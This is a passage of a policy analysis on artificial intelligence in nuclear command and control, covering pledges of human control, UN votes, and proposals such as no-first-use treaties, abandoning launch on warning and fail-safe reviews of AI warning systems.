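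Before the alarm, the officers would choose between a warning system with fewer false alarms and one with fewer missed attacks. They would also decide whether to pay for faster advice. If Saltini's argument from doctrine is right, the first-use groups would pay more to decide faster whether to escalate, even if their missiles were safe. If Horowitz and colleagues' argument is right, the groups with vulnerable missiles would pay more, even if they had promised no first use. In a further version, some officers could have orders to ride out any attack and others to be ready to launch on warning.

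The experiment would need more people than most studies of officials have recruited. If 8% of one group and 18% of another would accept a false alarm, as with the cadets and civilians, researchers would need about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four groups would need roughly 700 people in total.

Testing language models this way would be much cheaper. Jensen and colleagues have published their prompts, so researchers could add a sentence stating a doctrine and leave everything else unchanged. The results would not show how officers behave, but they would help developers of decision-support software, because software that did not account for a government's no-first-use promise would keep producing options its leaders had ruled out.

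Even officers may treat a doctrine they have read about for ten minutes as a rule of the game, rather than respond as they would to one they had trained under for years. Researchers could instead compare Chinese and American officers, who have trained under their own countries' doctrines. But the two groups would also differ in language, training and trust in their superiors, so the effect of doctrine would still be hard to isolate.

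## Pledges of human control and proposals to change doctrine

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China did so in joint statements, and Pakistan did so in its submission to the United Nations. Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons.

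### The wording of the pledges

Britain, France and the United States made the first joint pledge in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review contains a similar pledge, but it requires a human "in the loop" and refers to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

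In ChinaTalk's podcast transcript *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials describe the origins of the American pledge. Chris McGuire suggested such a pledge while at the White House in mid-2021. He recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea weird, and that it got into the review almost because they had bigger concerns. McGuire thinks AI belongs throughout NC3, especially in early warning, as long as the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and he never wanted to exclude it. The published pledge is broader than his condition because the word "informing" extends it beyond the decision itself.

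The American pledge with China is narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, says Washington had worked for a couple of years to secure this statement. He describes it as the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting rather than an agreement.

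A year later, China's arms control white paper returned to an older, vaguer formula, which calls for keeping "relevant weapons systems" under human control. It is unclear whether these include nuclear weapons. The change in wording is weak evidence of a retreat, because a passage about military AI in general would naturally use general wording, and China has not publicly withdrawn its 2024 statement.

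The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution adopted on 1 December 2025. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

| Text | Warning and assessment | Options put to a leader | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order |
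|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and US, 2022 | If "critical to informing" the decision | If "critical to informing" the decision | Covered | Covered |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| General Assembly, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data, reports a 97% chance of attack and gives a president three possible responses, with four minutes left to choose. If the president made the choice, this would fully comply with the Biden–Xi statement. Under the 2022 pledge, people would also have to help produce the 97% figure and the three options, but an officer who glanced at them might be enough. The General Assembly's text requires oversight at every step but doesn't define oversight.

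### The vote and the conferences

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained. China did not vote against it, so it must have abstained. "Nuclear weapons state" often means only the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, so the commentary does not establish how India and Pakistan voted.

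Five of the six states that allow first use opposed the resolution, and neither of the two that promise no first use did. Doctrine may have played a part, but it doesn't easily explain Britain's vote, since Britain has little use for fast AI in its nuclear force and had already promised in 2022 much of what the resolution calls for.

The United States gave its objections mostly in general terms. It told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the obstacle to disarmament was not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the failure of China and Russia to engage in arms control, according to the UN transcript, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It also opposed a companion resolution on military AI, which it thought could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military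 Use of AI* presents the US vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook.

That outlook cannot explain the British and French votes, because neither country opposed the companion resolution. They must have objected to something specific to the nuclear text, perhaps the breadth of its demand or its call to publish how they put human control into practice, but this is an inference from the votes.

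Mexico, which introduced the resolution, had tried to make it easy to accept, telling the committee that the text created no new process and cost nothing, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition without winning over the nuclear-weapon states. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance AI's risks against its opportunities. Switzerland supported the resolution but thought it neglected the issues specific to human control of nuclear weapons.

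The 2026 NPT review conference, which might have produced a text that the five recognised nuclear powers accepted, ended in May without consensus. It failed even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The two previous review conferences had also failed. Even an agreed text would not have bound India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which says it has left.

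At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, called on all nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (WGAU, 2026) reports that those states had boycotted the conference. So the countries most willing to support a broad rule have no nuclear command systems it would apply to.

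The United States and China were planning government talks on AI in September 2026, and Presidents Trump and Xi expected to meet in Washington on 24 September. Shortly before, two participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue published proposals for both governments. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggested red lines against AI that decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems on its own. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals as of 17 September, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

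### How opposed doctrines fit one sentence

The United States allows first use of nuclear weapons and China promises never to use them first, yet both could endorse the 2024 sentence on human control because it covers who decides to use the weapons, not when or why. Neither had to give up any software. The sentence does not restrict the use of AI to detect and assess an attack quickly, which is mainly what a state needs from AI to launch on warning, or to compare options for limited strikes.

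In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission of analysing vast data streams, according to the Arms Control Association. He was describing the command as a whole, so his remark does not prove that AI is in the formal warning chain, but the Biden–Xi statement would not prevent him from putting it there.

The pledge may also cover less of a nuclear war than it seems to. McGuire assumes that once nuclear weapons "start flying", AI would probably make many decisions, possibly including some about using more of them. He insists on a human decision only for the first use. In Vaddi's example, a president approves a plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then choose and hit the launchers. He says no American nuclear delivery system can do this now. A counterforce doctrine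 would create demand for such weapons, because mobile launchers may move before anyone can approve each strike.

Jiang wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Talks on autonomous conventional weapons offer a possible starting point. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report in which states wanted operators to have enough information about a weapon and its surroundings, and to be able to limit its tasks, change its mission or switch it off. The information requirement would apply well to nuclear warning. The ability to interrupt a weapon's mission would help little after a launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

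### A treaty against first use

China circulated a draft treaty in 1994 under which the five recognised nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, and it renewed the proposal in 2024. India has long supported a global agreement of this kind. Some members of the US Congress have called for the United States to make such a promise unilaterally.

If governments trusted such a treaty, they would think a surprise attack less likely and have less reason to believe an alarm. In the earlier examples, a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of attack during a crisis made an alarm 99% likely to be real. If the treaty cut the chance of attack tenfold, the alarm would still be about 91% likely to be real, above the 50% threshold at which the state with vulnerable missiles should launch. The state's confidence in the alarm would fall below that threshold only if the treaty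 made an attack about a hundred times less likely. A treaty that left forces unchanged would therefore do little to reduce the demand for fast warning.

It would do more to reduce demand for software that plans limited first strikes, but the Pentagon could still want similar software to plan responses to a Russian or Chinese strike.

The main difficulty with a no-first-use promise is verification, because no inspector can check in advance what a leader would do in a war. The Soviet Union made such a promise in 1982, but East German documents later showed that Warsaw Pact forces had practised using nuclear weapons early in a war. Supporters can reply that a treaty could also require visible changes, such as storing warheads away from missiles. China would then have to reverse some of its recent moves towards higher readiness, which would show how much it was willing to give up for its proposal.

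America's allies would also object, since the United States would be giving up a threat meant to protect them from conventional attack. Supporters reply that stronger conventional forces would protect allies better than a threat to start a nuclear war, which an enemy may not believe. This is a fair argument for allies whose defences can hold, but it is much less reassuring to an ally that expects to lose territory before help arrives.

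The negotiators would also have to decide whether launching on warning counts as first use. China's former arms control chief said it would violate a no-first-use policy, but the country's 2013 military textbook treats it as retaliation, so China would have to choose between the two positions. If the treaty banned launching on warning, it would reduce the demand for rapid assessment far more than a no-first-use promise alone.

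### Giving up launch on warning

Governments could also give up launch on warning without such a treaty. *How to Avert a Nuclear War*, by the retired generals James Cartwright of the United States and Vladimir Dvorkin of Russia, asked both countries' presidents to remove it from their strategies together and to stop practising it in exercises. Since 2007, a group of non-nuclear states including New Zealand and Switzerland has argued at the United Nations for lower alert levels.

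This directly reduces the demand for AI. A government that has to ride out an attack before retaliating gains little from faster assessment, and it has more time to check the results when it uses AI for other tasks.

Critics worry most that an enemy expecting no launch on warning may think it can destroy missiles in their silos. This is less alarming for the United States than it sounds. If Russia aimed two warheads at each of the 400 American silo-based missiles, it would use 800 warheads, which is, by outside estimates, nearly half of those it has deployed. Most of the American missiles carry only one warhead, so Russia would use about twice as many warheads as it destroyed, and it would still face American submarines.

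Giving up early launch would be harder for China, because its submarines are less likely to survive and its silos would be exposed to the same kind of attack. It would probably want limits on American counterforce weapons or missile defences in return, but Washington has shown little interest in offering them. Britain and France could give up early launch without losing anything they need.

No outsider can verify that a launch plan has changed. Governments could make the change visible by removing warheads or blocking silo doors, but in a crisis each side might then race to undo those steps before the other. Changing policy without physical measures avoids that race, and the country that does so benefits even if its rival does not believe it. If two rivals' warning systems produce false alarms equally often and both would launch on them, one country can halve the combined risk of a mistaken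 launch by changing its own policy.

Su and colleagues find that states seem instead to be holding more firmly to launching before an attack lands. They think shared worry about AI errors in such a posture could still create an opening for negotiations, and suggest that governments identify which features of AI they find destabilising. Software that hides disagreement between sensors would be a sensible place to start. Governments could agree never to launch on a fused assessment unless officers had seen separate reports of the attack from at least two sensors. This would keep launch on warning but stop one software fault from satisfying both checks.

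### More time for leaders

Two former American officials, Sam Nunn and Ernest Moniz, have campaigned to give leaders more time to decide. One way would be for Russia and the United States to keep their missile submarines farther from each other's coasts. In the earlier American timetable, detection, consultation, transmission and launch took 20 minutes, which left the president no time to decide about a missile arriving in 15. If submarines stayed more than 6,000 kilometres away, their missiles would take roughly 25 minutes to arrive, and the president would have about five minutes to decide. The added distance would gain about ten minutes, compared with three from faster software.

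But neither navy could prove where its submarines were without making them easier to destroy. A country could also break the agreement in a crisis, when the extra minutes would matter most. The agreement might still help in calmer times, because finding a submarine close to shore would be a warning.

Governments could make those minutes more useful by communicating better. Jiang proposed a US–Chinese military hotline for incidents involving AI, so that one side could explain that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two militaries already have a crisis hotline, but experts including Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University have questioned its usefulness, AsiaOne reports. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Freeman wrote in January that they may need days to agree on a response before talking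 to Washington.

Such delays would make an AI hotline nearly useless during a missile attack. They would do somewhat less harm after a suspicious cyber operation, which might unfold over hours. Routine notices that officers can send without new political approval would partly avoid the problem. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile tests, and a similar arrangement could cover large tests of autonomous systems, though it would not help with an unexpected malfunction.

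Even with more time, leaders might spend it waiting for one more assessment from a program that has already given them a wrong answer.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of how a country's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress called for another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold these reviews regularly and cover AI in them. It warns that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately, assumptions that may not hold for AI.

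Reviewers could plant a fault in fusion software during an exercise and count how many officers relayed the false alarm. They could also trace where an AI-written summary goes after it leaves the analyst who requested it. Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 pledge requires such tests. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

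Testing provides limited evidence about very rare errors. If a system completes n independent simulated days without a false alarm, engineers can be 95% confident that its true daily rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 days without one, or more than 800 years. A computer could simulate these days quickly, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulation's model of jamming, broken sensors and an enemy trying to fool the system.

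The usual objection to a review is that it would produce a list of weaknesses useful to an enemy. A government can keep the list secret and still fix the problems, so it benefits without having to trust its rivals, but those rivals would have to take its word that the review was honest. Governments could share their methods without sharing the results, and Perry World House points out that this is easier with AI than with most military technology because companies have already published many of their standards and testing practices.

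It also answers the objection that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to keep up. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so rules made now would apply to systems that keep changing for years, not months. Reviews would still have to be frequent, because an update can change how a model behaves even when its task stays the same.

A successful review could also make officials more willing to use AI in warning or planning. That would be reasonable for a task they can check, such as predicting which parts will fail. For a launch-on-warning system, honest reviewers might have to report that nobody can establish the error rate the policy depends on. Leaders would then have to decide whether to keep the policy.
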